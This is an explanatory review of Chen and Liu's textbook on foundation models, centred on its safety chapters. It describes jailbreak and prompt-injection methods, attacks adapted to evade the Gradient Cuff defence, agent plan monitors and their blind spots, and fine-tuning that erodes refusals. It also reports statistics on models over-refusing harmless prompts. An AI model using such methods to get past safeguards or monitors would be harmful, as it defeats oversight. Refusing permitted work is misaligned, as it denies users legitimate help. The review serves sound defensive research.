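# Introduction to Foundation Models, the textbook by Pin-Yu Chen and Sijia Liu

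## What the book is and where it places safety

*Introduction to Foundation Models* (Springer, 2025) is a textbook by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research and Sijia Liu of Michigan State University for newcomers and experienced researchers. It has 18 chapters and xiii + 310 pages. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known kinds are large language models (LLMs), which predict and generate text, and diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. The last seven chapters are on trust and safety. They cover ways of testing these models, attacking and defending them, and telling machine-written text from human writing.

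Chen and Liu wrote the book themselves rather than editing a collection of chapters. Library catalogues list it as "by" both of them, and Chen's publication list marks a 2024 book on federated learning "(editors)" but not this one. Schmidt Sciences' profile of Liu dates the book 2024, but the catalogues give 2025, and the bookseller Booktopia dates the electronic edition 12 June 2025. This account of the book is based on its publisher's description, chapter titles and catalogue records. The research described under each subject comes from separate papers and talks, mostly the authors' own, and matching it to a chapter is an inference.

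### The authors

Chen received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2016 and is a principal research scientist at IBM. According to his MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab profile, he mainly studies adversarial machine learning, which covers how people can deliberately make models fail and how to prevent it. He has contributed to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for running such attacks and defences.

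Liu earned a doctorate at Syracuse University, also in 2016, then spent a year at Michigan and three at the MIT-IBM lab, according to his Michigan State University profile. His recent work focuses on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A second textbook, *Machine Unlearning for Governance of Foundation Models* by Liu, Liu and Baracaldo, followed in May 2026.

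Chen and Liu have published together since at least 2017. In 2020 they co-wrote a primer on zeroth-order optimization, a family of methods that improve a result by querying a system and observing its output, without access to its internal workings. These methods are useful for attacking models as well as training them.

### The basic terms

Developers first pre-train a foundation model on a very large body of mostly unlabelled data, from which it learns general patterns. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In the workshop slides *Exploring and Mitigating Safety Risks for Generative AI*, Chen (2025) writes the parameters of a simple adapted model as θ = {φ, W}, where φ is the large pre-trained network and W is a small final layer that turns its output into answers for one task. Developers can adapt the model by training only W, which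 is called linear probing, or by training both φ and W, which is called full fine-tuning.

Safety alignment is training that makes a model follow its developer's intentions, including refusing harmful requests. It usually comes after pre-training and before release. Customers can fine-tune many models after release, so alignment training is often not the last training a model gets.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs or data to make it fail. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, define the field as the study of worst-case performance. Ordinary accuracy measures average performance, as the share of test examples a model gets right. A model can score very well on average even when almost every example it gets right is close to another that it gets wrong.

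The standard case is an image classifier. Take an image x with correct label y, and add a small change δ. One common way of writing the attacker's problem is:

minimise g(δ | x, y, θ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The attacker's budget, ε, limits the size of the change to the image, and the subscript p sets how to measure that size. With p = ∞, ε caps the change to any single pixel; with p = 0, it caps the number of pixels changed. The function g is the loss the attacker minimizes. A simple choice is the negative of the classifier's error, so minimizing g maximizes the error. If the attack works, the classifier labels a picture that still looks like a bagel "piano".

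How the attacker solves this depends on what they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute which pixel changes raise the error fastest. Projected gradient descent, a widely used method, repeatedly moves the image in that direction and then pulls it back inside the budget. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers and has to estimate the same direction from many queries. Zeroth-order optimization is a way to do this.

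The definition requires specifying what the attacker can do and a clear test of failure, which is easy for an image of a bagel but much harder for a conversation.

### The three parts

The publisher's description of *Introduction to Foundation Models* presents the book in three parts, with these chapters:

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| I. Fundamentals | 1 Foundation Models and Generative AI; 2 Neural Networks; 3 Learning and Generalization of Vision Transformers; 4 Formalizing In-Context Learning in Transformers |
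| II. Advanced topics | 5 Automated Visual Prompting; 6 Prompting Large Language Models with Privacy; 7 Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Foundation Models; 8 Large Language Models Meet Time Series; 9 Large Language Models Meet Speech Recognition; 10 Benchmarking Foundation Models using Synthetic Datasets; 11 Machine Unlearning for Foundation Models |
| III. Trust and safety | 12 Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models; 13 Attacks and Defenses on Aligned Large Language Models; 14 Safety Risks in Fine-tuning Large Language Models; 15 Watermarks for Large Language Models; 16 AI-Generated Text Detection; 17 Backdoor Risks in Diffusion Models; 18 Prompt Engineering for Safety Red-teaming (with diffusion models that turn text into images as the case study) |

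Part I is largely theory. It covers transformers, the neural-network design behind most current foundation models, and in-context learning, the models' ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing their parameters. Part II is mostly about adaptation, which means getting an existing model to do something new by changing its prompt, parameters or inputs. Chapter 8, for instance, covers using a model trained on text to forecast and classify series of measurements over time.

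The book covers safety last, in Part III, after theory and adaptation. This order suits teaching because students need to understand fine-tuning (chapter 7) before they study its risks (chapter 14), and attacks that work through prompts are easier to understand for someone who knows what prompts can do. The order is not a ranking of importance. Part III has as many chapters as Part II and nearly twice as many as Part I, and the publisher's description says the book should help readers build "safer and more trustworthy AI technologies".

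A drawback of this order is that it presents safety mainly as something to check in a model that already exists. Chen has argued for a wider view. His September 2022 talk, *AI Model Inspector*, proposed an automated pipeline that looks for risks throughout a model's life, from data collection through training and testing to deployment. The chapters of Part III touch on several of those stages, including fine-tuning, prompts, outputs, and backdoors (hidden behaviours planted during training), but none of the seven titles mentions the collection or filtering of pre-training data.

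The chapter on machine unlearning is the last in Part II, just before the safety chapters of Part III. It fits there because unlearning changes a trained model's parameters much as fine-tuning does, but it could as easily have opened Part III, since people use it to remove private data or dangerous knowledge. Liu's 2026 book puts the same subject under "governance". Chapter 6, on prompting with privacy, could also count as safety material, because researchers usually treat privacy as part of trustworthiness. Seven chapters cover safety by the book's own division, and a broader definition would bring the total to eight or nine.

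### Where the approach comes from

Much of Part III can be traced to Chen and Hsieh's *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* (2022). That book is similar in length, at 298 pages, and deals mainly with image classifiers. Its five parts cover preliminaries, attack, verification, defence, and applications. Chen and Hsieh wanted to change how people evaluate models. As TechTalks (2023) summarised their case, a model's score on a standard test set does not indicate how it will hold up under attack, and some studies found that higher accuracy often went with greater sensitivity to small adversarial changes. They proposed also measuring the attack success rate, the size of the change an attack needs, and, for black-box attacks, the number of queries.

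Several subjects carry over from the 2022 book to the 2025 one. The older book has a section on backdoor attacks and chapters on reprogramming models for new tasks and on watermarking. Watermarking carries over only loosely, because model watermarking helps an owner show that a model is theirs, whereas an LLM watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the text a model generates.

The 2025 book seems to have dropped verification, which means proving mathematically that no change within a given budget can alter a model's answer. Chen's earlier book with Hsieh gave the subject four chapters, but no chapter title in the new one mentions it, and the safety part appears to rest on testing alone. Verification was the part of the older field that offered guarantees. An attack can show that a model is unsafe, but a failed attack does not show that it is safe, since a better attacker might succeed.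 The omission is probably a fair reflection of the state of research, because such proofs are hard to scale to models with billions of parameters, and there is no agreed equivalent of the budget for a paragraph of English.

Chen and Liu's joint survey, also from 2022, sorts the field in nearly the same way, into attack, defence, verification and new applications. As practical motivation, they cite a survey of 28 organisations, 25 of which did not know how to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper covers only classification tasks and leaves out privacy attacks, such as working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

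Chen and Liu moved from classifiers to foundation models in *Foundational Robustness of Foundation Models*, a tutorial they taught on 5 December 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its abstract credits these models with learning general representations and handling new tasks from few or no examples. It also says they bring "unprecedented challenges and considerable risks in robustness and privacy", which it attributes to the excessive volume of data and the complexity of the networks. Abstracts don't normally include measurements to support such claims, and this one has none, but "unprecedented" is a strong word for risks that Chen and Liu had been studying in smaller models for years.

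The outline on the NeurIPS (2022) tutorial page lists the basics of foundation models and robustness, "deep dives" on computer vision and code, a live coding session, and a panel discussion, in that order. It has no session on chatbots; OpenAI had released ChatGPT five days before the tutorial. In the later textbook, five of the seven safety chapters are about language models.

Chen's 2025 slides reuse the tutorial's definitions. They separate three kinds of robustness:

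- Adversarial robustness: an input changed slightly by an attacker should get the same answer as the original.
- Out-of-distribution generalization: the model should keep giving right answers when the data shift in some natural way.
- Out-of-distribution detection: the model should recognise an input unlike anything it learned from. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs should answer "unknown" when shown something else.

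In the same slides, Chen argues that "we don't need to build AI safety guardrails from scratch" and pairs older problems with newer ones: adversarial examples with problematic prompts, data poisoning and backdoors with contaminated data and malicious instructions, and out-of-distribution generalization with alignment.

The first two pairings are convincing. In each, someone chooses an input or training data to cause a failure, and the old questions about what the attacker can see and how many tries they get still apply. The third pairing is weaker. Generalization is about whether a model keeps giving the right answers in new conditions, which presupposes that people already agree on what those answers are. A good part of alignment is deciding which answers are right and then getting the model to give them.

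### What the scope covers and what it leaves out

Other overviews include more under safety. In 2024 Usman Anwar and colleagues set out 18 open challenges in making language models safe, grouped into scientific understanding of the models, methods for developing and deploying them, and the social and technical problems around their use. The challenges cover interpretability, agents and governance. *Safety at Scale* (2025) is closer to Chen and Liu's book because it organises the safety of large models around attacks and defences. However, it ends with calls for better data practices and international collaboration, and a later version of the survey has agents in its title.

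Another textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* by Tong Xiao and Jingbo Zhu, has four main chapters, on pre-training, generative models, prompting and methods for aligning a model. Chen and Liu's book has one chapter title on attacking and defending aligned models and another on how fine-tuning puts safety at risk, but none on how to align a model in the first place.

Five large subjects have no chapter named for them in the book: preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between possible answers; interpretability, or working out from a model's internals why it does what it does; the oversight of models more capable than their supervisors; agents that act through software tools; and governance. The chapter titles show which subjects the authors thought worth a chapter of their own, but not everything the chapters cover. Chapter 13, for example, has the word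 "aligned" in its title and presumably explains somewhere how models become aligned.

Chen has since argued explicitly for a narrow, measurable scope. The 2025 slides define "computational safety" as the set of safety problems that can be written as a hypothesis test, a choice between two statements based on data. For a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets an aligned model to produce what it was trained to refuse, the null hypothesis is that the input is legitimate, and the alternative is that it is an attempt to get past the model's guardrails. Chen gives six examples, four of which (jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning, watermarks and AI-generated content) correspond to chapters 13 to 16.

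Treating safety as hypothesis testing has many advantages. A hypothesis test has error rates, so two defences can be compared on the same data, and anyone can see which is weaker. The error rates also reveal a defence's drawbacks, since a filter that blocks every attack by blocking every prompt will have a terrible false-alarm rate. Students can run the experiments themselves. The history of adversarial machine learning also suggests that safety claims nobody has tried to break are not worth much, which is a useful lesson even if it is all a student learns from Part III.

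The case against begins with Chen's own concession in the slides that, for generative models, the hypothesis depends on context and is hard to define precisely, and that testing it involves using another AI model as the judge. In the image case, anyone could check with simple arithmetic whether δ was within budget. When a second model is the judge, the measured error rate also includes the judge's mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool both models.

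A more basic worry is that this way of choosing problems favours those that already have a test. A definition of safety built on labelled examples will tend to leave out the others, however important they are. The clearest example is oversight of stronger models, where people may be unable to judge a model's answers well enough to label the examples needed to compute an error rate.

Neither author seems to think the subject is limited to the book's narrow scope. Chen's slides from October 2025 include agents and multi-agent systems among the ways people use generative AI, and Chen also co-presents Huang, Zhou and colleagues' *Towards Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Generative Foundation Models*, a later tutorial that covers social responsibility and governance. Some of the textbook's gaps may therefore come more from its date and 310-page length than from conviction. For teaching, the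 most important gap is preference training, because chapters 13 and 14 are about how it fails, but no chapter title indicates that the book explains it. A lecturer using Part III could fill this gap with the alignment chapter from Xiao and Zhu.

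## Measuring trustworthiness and resisting hostile prompts

Chapters 12, 13 and 18 of *Introduction to Foundation Models* are about testing models and defending them against people who want them to misbehave. Chapter 12 covers trustworthiness, an umbrella term for measurable properties such as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. Chapter 18 covers red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures so that developers can measure and fix them.

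### Trustworthiness as separate measurements

Chen was one of more than 60 co-authors of *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to measure these properties side by side. The team reviewed 600 papers and chose eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They then tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets. The tests covered only the first six dimensions because the team found transparency and accountability too hard to benchmark. Those two depend largely on what a developer discloses and answers for, which can't be measured by prompting a model.

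Models that were more capable overall also tended to be more trustworthy. Proprietary models usually beat those with freely downloadable parameters, but Meta's Llama 2 did better than proprietary models on many tasks. Even GPT-4, the best model at recognising stereotypes, was only 65% accurate. Nearly all the models leaked some private information in a test based on the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's messages.

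Sun and colleagues also found that many models were too cautious. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of the harmless prompts in one test. A safety score based only on harmful prompts would not measure these refusals.

A model can do well on one dimension and badly on another partly because some of the goals conflict, and partly because different parts of its training affect different scores. For instance, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does not correct the false or outdated claims in its training data. Models in the study became much more truthful when they could draw on outside sources, which has little to do with refusals.

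In a 2025 successor, also with Chen as a co-author, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, extended the measurements to image generators and to models that take both images and text. Their scores out of 100 for three image generators show how uneven the results can be:

| Image generator | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy | Average |
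|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView-3-Plus | 32.1 | 71.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| DALL-E 3 | 44.8 | 94.0 | 66.1 | 94.4 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 35.0 | 47.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 84.8 | 68.9 |

CogView-3-Plus had the highest average of the eight generators tested, although DALL-E 3 beat it by 23 points on safety. The average gives every dimension equal weight, so CogView's lead on privacy and fairness more than made up the difference. Someone choosing a generator for a children's website would probably want different weights.

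The averages for language models have a more basic problem, very probably a copying error. In the table of results, the fairness score matches the privacy score to two decimal places for 16 of the 19 models, and the averages include the repeated figures. The top three models are only about 0.1 points apart, so their order means little.

### Why fixed tests wear out

*TrustLLM* used fixed datasets, which become less useful as tests over time. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because the answers were in that data. Developers also release new models, with new uses, faster than researchers can assemble large test sets by hand.

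Huang and colleagues responded with TrustGen, a system that keeps producing new tests. Of its three modules, a "metadata curator" gathers fresh material, for example with an agent that browses the web, a "test case builder" turns the material into test questions, and a "contextual variator" rewrites the questions in different forms so that a model's score depends less on their wording.

This makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising answers, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores lower this year than another did last year, the questions may simply have been harder. Testers can deal with this by running old and new models on the same fresh questions, though this means testing the old models again. Generated questions can also contain mistakes.

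### What counts as a jailbreak

If a user asks when a bridge opened and the model gives the wrong year, that is an ordinary error, because the user wanted the right answer and nobody tried to cause the mistake. If someone asks for help with a crime and the model declines, its safety alignment has worked. A jailbreak happens when someone disguises or rewords such a request and the model answers it, whereas a hostile prompt that the model refuses is only an attempt.

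Both white-box and black-box attackers can jailbreak a model. Black-box attackers, who see only the model's replies, often use a second language model to revise their prompts. The simplest methods use no feedback and put the request in a form that safety training covered poorly.

Jailbreaks can do more harm now that people have connected models to other systems. According to the abstract of *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, a 2025 ICML tutorial, attackers first used jailbreaks to get harmful text, but later began trying to make software agents violate users' privacy or robots do physical harm.

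### Gradient Cuff, a defence in detail

One of Chen's own defences shows how the hypothesis-testing view of safety works in practice. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, started from the fact that language models choose their words partly at random. The same hostile prompt may therefore get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. For a prompt x, they define the refusal loss as:

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

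where p(x) is the probability that the model refuses. A refusal loss near 0 means that the model almost always refuses the prompt, and a loss near 1 means that it almost always answers. Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so the defender puts the same prompt to the model N times and counts the refusals:

f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals ÷ N)

A reply counts as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". The defence then applies two checks before the user gets an answer:

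1. **Sampling.** If f(x) is below 0.5, the system rejects the prompt. With N = 10, this means that at least six of the ten sampled replies were refusals.
2. **Steepness.** If the prompt passes, the system estimates how sharply f changes when the prompt changes slightly. It rejects the prompt if the result is above a threshold, t.

The steepness check is based on Hu and colleagues' finding that f tends to change more sharply around hostile prompts than around harmless ones. A plausible explanation is that a jailbreak only just disguises a forbidden request, so a small disturbance can make the model refuse again. Small changes to a harmless request, such as one for a pasta recipe, don't turn it into something the model would refuse.

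To estimate steepness, the defender works with the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The defender adds the same small random change, μu, to every word's list, samples another N replies, and sees how much f has moved. Repeating this for P random directions gives:

g(x) = Σᵢ [(f(x changed by μuᵢ) − f(x)) ÷ μ] uᵢ, for i = 1 to P

The defender measures steepness as ‖g(x)‖, the length of the vector g(x), and compares it with t. The steepness has to be estimated because f comes from searching sampled text for phrases, which has no derivative. The defender estimates it using zeroth-order optimization, and Hu and colleagues cite Chen and Liu's primer on that method.

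The defender sets the threshold t using only harmless prompts, so it isn't tied to the attacks known at the time. They choose the largest acceptable false-refusal rate, σ, and then pick a t that keeps total refusals on a set of harmless prompts within that rate. Suppose there are 1,000 such prompts and σ is 5%, which allows 50 refusals. If the sampling check already rejects 12 prompts, t has to be high enough that the steepness check rejects no more than 38 of the rest.

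Hu and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using 100 harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. With σ at 5%, the average results were:

| Model | Attacks refused, sampling check only | Attacks refused, both checks | Harmless prompts refused, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | 29.6% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The steepness check helped Vicuna most, because the sampling check works only if the model already tends to refuse. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals would probably weaken this defence too.

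Some competing defences refused more attacks but also far more harmless prompts. Safe-Decoding, which trains an extra model to steer the protected model towards safe replies, refused 88.0% of attacks on Vicuna but also 28.0% of harmless prompts. LLaMA-Guard, a separately trained filter, did about as well as Gradient Cuff on Vicuna, refusing 77.3% of attacks and 4.0% of harmless prompts, but did worse on LLaMA-2.

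Because most users are not attackers, a filter with a false-refusal rate of only 3.4% can still refuse far more harmless prompts than attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak attempt, a filter with Vicuna's rates would refuse about 34 harmless prompts for every 1,000 it received and catch the one attack about three-quarters of the time. The false-refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts the tester uses. Hu and colleagues took theirs from ordinary chatbot conversations, and LLaMA-2 refused only about 1% of them under the sampling check alone. In *TrustLLM*'s test of over-caution, a model of the same family and size refused 57% of harmless prompts. A nurse asking about overdoses could therefore face a false-refusal rate much higher than σ.

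The checks also take a lot of computation. When N and P are both 10, the model may have to generate 110 replies to judge one prompt, although it can produce many of them in parallel. The defence requires access to the model's internal word representations, so only the model's developer or someone with a copy of its parameters can run it.

Chen has since co-written *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which proposes a gentler response to suspicious prompts. Instead of blocking a prompt, a separate "guardian" model adds a risk label and a short written warning to it, and the main model then answers with more caution. This makes false alarms much less disruptive for the user. However, the main model still has to act on the warning, and a jailbreak that has already worked on that model may also make it ignore the warning.

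### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to defences like Gradient Cuff is that their detection rates are usually measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Once a defence is public, attackers can tailor their attacks to it.

Hu and colleagues did test for this, which many researchers do not. They adapted three attacks to make the refusal loss less steep and tried each on both models. In five of the six cases, the share of attacks refused fell by about five percentage points or less. In the sixth, an attack on Vicuna in which a second language model revises the prompts, it fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. Losing about half of the detections is a serious failure, although Hu and colleagues describe the overall effect as mild. The same people designed these attacks and the defence, and a determined outsider might design stronger ones.

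In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. These results don't measure Gradient Cuff, but they are a good reason to treat the published detection rates for any such defence as a best case.

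The ICML tutorial's organisers were more optimistic. They credited two years of work on attacks and defences with making models safer, and said that OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 models withstood various jailbreaks. These views are compatible if the models resist common attacks but not a skilled attacker with plenty of time and computing power. A filter that stops casual attempts is still worth having, but developers should not rely on it alone where a single successful attack could do great harm.

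### Red-teaming image generators

Chen co-wrote two 2024 papers on text-to-image diffusion models, the case study in chapter 18: *Prompting4Debugging* with Chin and colleagues, and *Ring-A-Bell!* with Tsai and colleagues. The research found that safety measures that look reliable on a fixed set of prompts can fail when testers search for new prompts.

### Guardrails for agents

An AI agent with access to tools such as email or a database can delete a file or send a message itself, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer does damage only if somebody uses it. Chen's 2025 paper with Huang, Hua and colleagues, *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, therefore presents a guardrail that checks an agent's plan before the agent acts.

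The plan is a sequence of intended actions, T = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), each of which uses a tool. A small model called Safiron reads the whole sequence and outputs a verdict (harmless or risky), a category of risk and a brief explanation. Testers can count how often it is right or wrong, as they can with Gradient Cuff.

Training such a model takes many examples of dangerous plans, which are rare and seldom public. Huang and colleagues generated their own with a system called AuraGen. It writes a harmless plan and then corrupts it in one of four ways: changing a single step, replacing several steps in a row, abandoning the task partway for a harmful one, or taking a harmful detour before finishing as planned. The detour is the hardest to notice from the outcome. For example, an agent asked to send a report to a client might first send the company's customer list to a stranger. The client still gets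 the report, so anyone who checks only that will think the task went well. A separate model scores the corrupted plans on criteria such as whether the later steps still make sense, and the system discards those that score poorly.

Safiron learns first from these examples directly and then through reinforcement learning, which scores its verdicts. It gets 1 point for recognising a harmless plan or for flagging a risky one with the right category, and half a point if the category is wrong. A missed danger and a false alarm both score zero, which is a questionable choice for an agent that can do irreversible things. Gradient Cuff lets its operator choose how many false alarms to accept, but Safiron's basic output is a yes-or-no verdict with no comparable setting.

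Safiron beat the other models that Huang and colleagues tested on Pre-Exec Bench, a benchmark for plan checking. People verified the test cases, but the same team designed both the benchmark and Safiron's training data, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would check plans from real attackers.

Checking a plan in advance also misses whatever changes later. Nasr and colleagues define a prompt injection as an attempt by someone other than the user to change what the system does. If that person hides instructions in a web page, the agent may come across them only after its plan has passed the check. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that judges each proposed action during the task. That can catch a late change, but a series of actions can be dangerous even when each one looks harmless, such as opening a customer file, compressing it and uploading it.

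*PASTABench* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of existing guard models, which typically judge each decision on its own. It calls for a monitor that remembers what the agent has done and decides at every step whether danger is building and when to intervene. But frequent checks bring back the problem of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1% of harmless steps, and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks.

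## How later training can weaken, corrupt or remove what a model learned

Defences such as Gradient Cuff rely on the model's own tendency to refuse, and further training can change that tendency. Chapter 14 of *Introduction to Foundation Models* covers the safety risks of fine-tuning, many of which are accidental. Chapter 17 covers backdoors, which someone plants on purpose, and chapter 11 machine unlearning, in which developers try to remove something a model has learned.

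### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to help high-school students with homework. Because the training data contain nothing harmful, the company assumes the model will still refuse dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which Chen co-authored, tested that assumption on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

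They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to follow instructions about images. Each model went through the data once. The team then gave it 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5:

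| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama almost never gave a fully harmful answer. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, it gave one to about a sixth of the requests. Even small amounts of deliberately harmful training data did far more damage.

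The damage varied by category. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones, so a developer who tested only for hate speech, for example, could miss most of the damage.

Qi and colleagues also tried mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data. Adding 250 of them cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 left it at 22.1%, still four times the model's rate before fine-tuning.

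They suggested two possible causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, which would make a model trained only to help less inclined to refuse. Better training methods might prevent forgetting, but they would not remove a real conflict between the goals.

### How Safe LoRA works

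*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which Chen also co-wrote, proposes a way to repair a model after fine-tuning. The method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than updating all of a model's weights.

The weights in one layer form a grid of numbers, W. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a separate change, ΔW = ABᵀ, where A and B are much narrower grids whose width is called the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers. At the rank of 8 that Hsu and colleagues used, A and B together have only 65,536 numbers.

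Safe LoRA then adjusts ΔW in four steps:

1. **Find the alignment direction.** For each layer, subtract the weights of the unaligned model from those of the aligned one: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. For Llama 2, these can be the base and chat versions that Meta published.
2. **Project the update.** Calculate ĈΔW, where Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This keeps the part of the update that lies in the space V spans. A faster version uses C = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V.
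3. **Compare the two updates.** Measure how closely the direction of the projected update matches that of the original. A low score means that fine-tuning moved this layer away from the alignment direction.
4. **Replace the worst ones.** If the score is below a threshold, τ, use the projected update for that layer. Otherwise, keep the original.

The method needs no extra training or data, but it needs the weights of both versions of the model. So a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's website can't use it, although the company could.

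After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca with ordinary LoRA, 86.7% of its replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. Safe LoRA reduced this to 6.7%, compared with about 3% for the original model. The fine-tuned model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. The 86.7% figure overstates the damage, since GPT-4 gave the same replies an average harmfulness score of only 2.25 out of 5. Many of them contained no refusal phrase but would have been little help to someone trying to cause harm.

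Safe LoRA helped less on the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned this model to summarise dialogues, using only harmless examples, Safe LoRA reduced the rate of replies without a refusal from 7.3% to 7.0%, and the summaries became slightly worse. They left out the Alpaca results for this model because, at a suitable learning rate, fine-tuning raised the rate by only about three percentage points.

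The results are more convincing than the explanation. If V is a square matrix of full rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, the exact formula for Ĉ gives the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. Exact projection can therefore remove part of an update only if V lacks some directions. The faster version rescales each direction according to how strongly V contains it, so it isn't a true projection, and it can shrink the whole update.

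One test suggests that shrinking may matter a lot. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on harmful examples alone, then applied Safe LoRA to every layer. The model's rate of replies without a refusal returned to exactly its original value, and its MT-Bench score was 6.34, against 6.31 before any fine-tuning. One would expect these results if Safe LoRA had cancelled most of the training. It would be useful to test whether deleting ΔW from the same layers works as well. Even if it did, Safe LoRA could still be useful, since changing only about 11% of the layers restored most of Llama 2's refusals while keeping most of what it had learned about summarising.

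V is also only a rough guide to safety, because a chat model has learned to hold a conversation as well as to refuse. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) challenges the idea that safety has a separate direction, and cites earlier work in which freezing the parameters linked to safety did not preserve safety during fine-tuning.

### Competing explanations

Hsiung and colleagues, in a paper published at ACL 2026, argue that fine-tuning disturbs a model's alignment more when the fine-tuning data resembles the data used to align it. If so, a developer could reduce the risk by choosing alignment data unlike the data customers are likely to use for fine-tuning.

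*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the safety loss from fine-tuning to poor training settings. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each step, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each step. A high learning rate and small batches can move the parameters far from their starting values. With such settings changed, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers 4.6% of the time after training on Dolly, down from 16.0%, and 8.1% of the time after training on Alpaca, down from 18.5%.

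They also tried averaging the parameters at each step with a running average from earlier steps, which smooths out abrupt changes:

θ̄ₜ = ηθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η)θₜ

Here θₜ is the current set of parameters, θ̄ₜ is the average, and η sets how much weight the earlier average gets. Their results for Llama 2 after training on Dolly were:

| Training method | Unsafe answers, plain requests (AdvBench) | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Score on harmless prompts |
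|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
| Best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |
| Averaging | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0 |

Better settings helped much less against jailbreaks than against plain requests. They also lowered the score on harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming more reluctant to answer anything. Averaging largely avoided that problem. But the comparison has no jailbreak figure for the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributed to the remaining 37.3%.

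Kim and colleagues' data also include a case that doesn't fit the similarity explanation. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, the model gave almost no unsafe answers. Yet ORCA was more similar to a set of safety examples than Dolly or Alpaca was, so by that explanation it should have been more damaging. This is only weak evidence against Hsiung and colleagues' explanation, because all three similarity scores were close to zero and the safety examples came from a public dataset that may not resemble the data Meta used to align Llama 2.

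The evidence for the settings explanation is stronger. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, although they still saw clear damage with Meta's recommended settings. Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's parameters and found that it stopped refusing harmful requests well before it lost its general ability. They also found that models whose parameters had moved further tended to give more unsafe answers. They interpret this using an idea from a 2024 paper that Chen co-wrote, the "safety basin", which is a region of parameter values within which a model stays safe.

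At least part of the damage that Safe LoRA repaired in its best result may have been avoidable, because Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 with a learning rate two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for their main results, and a batch size of 5 instead of 128.

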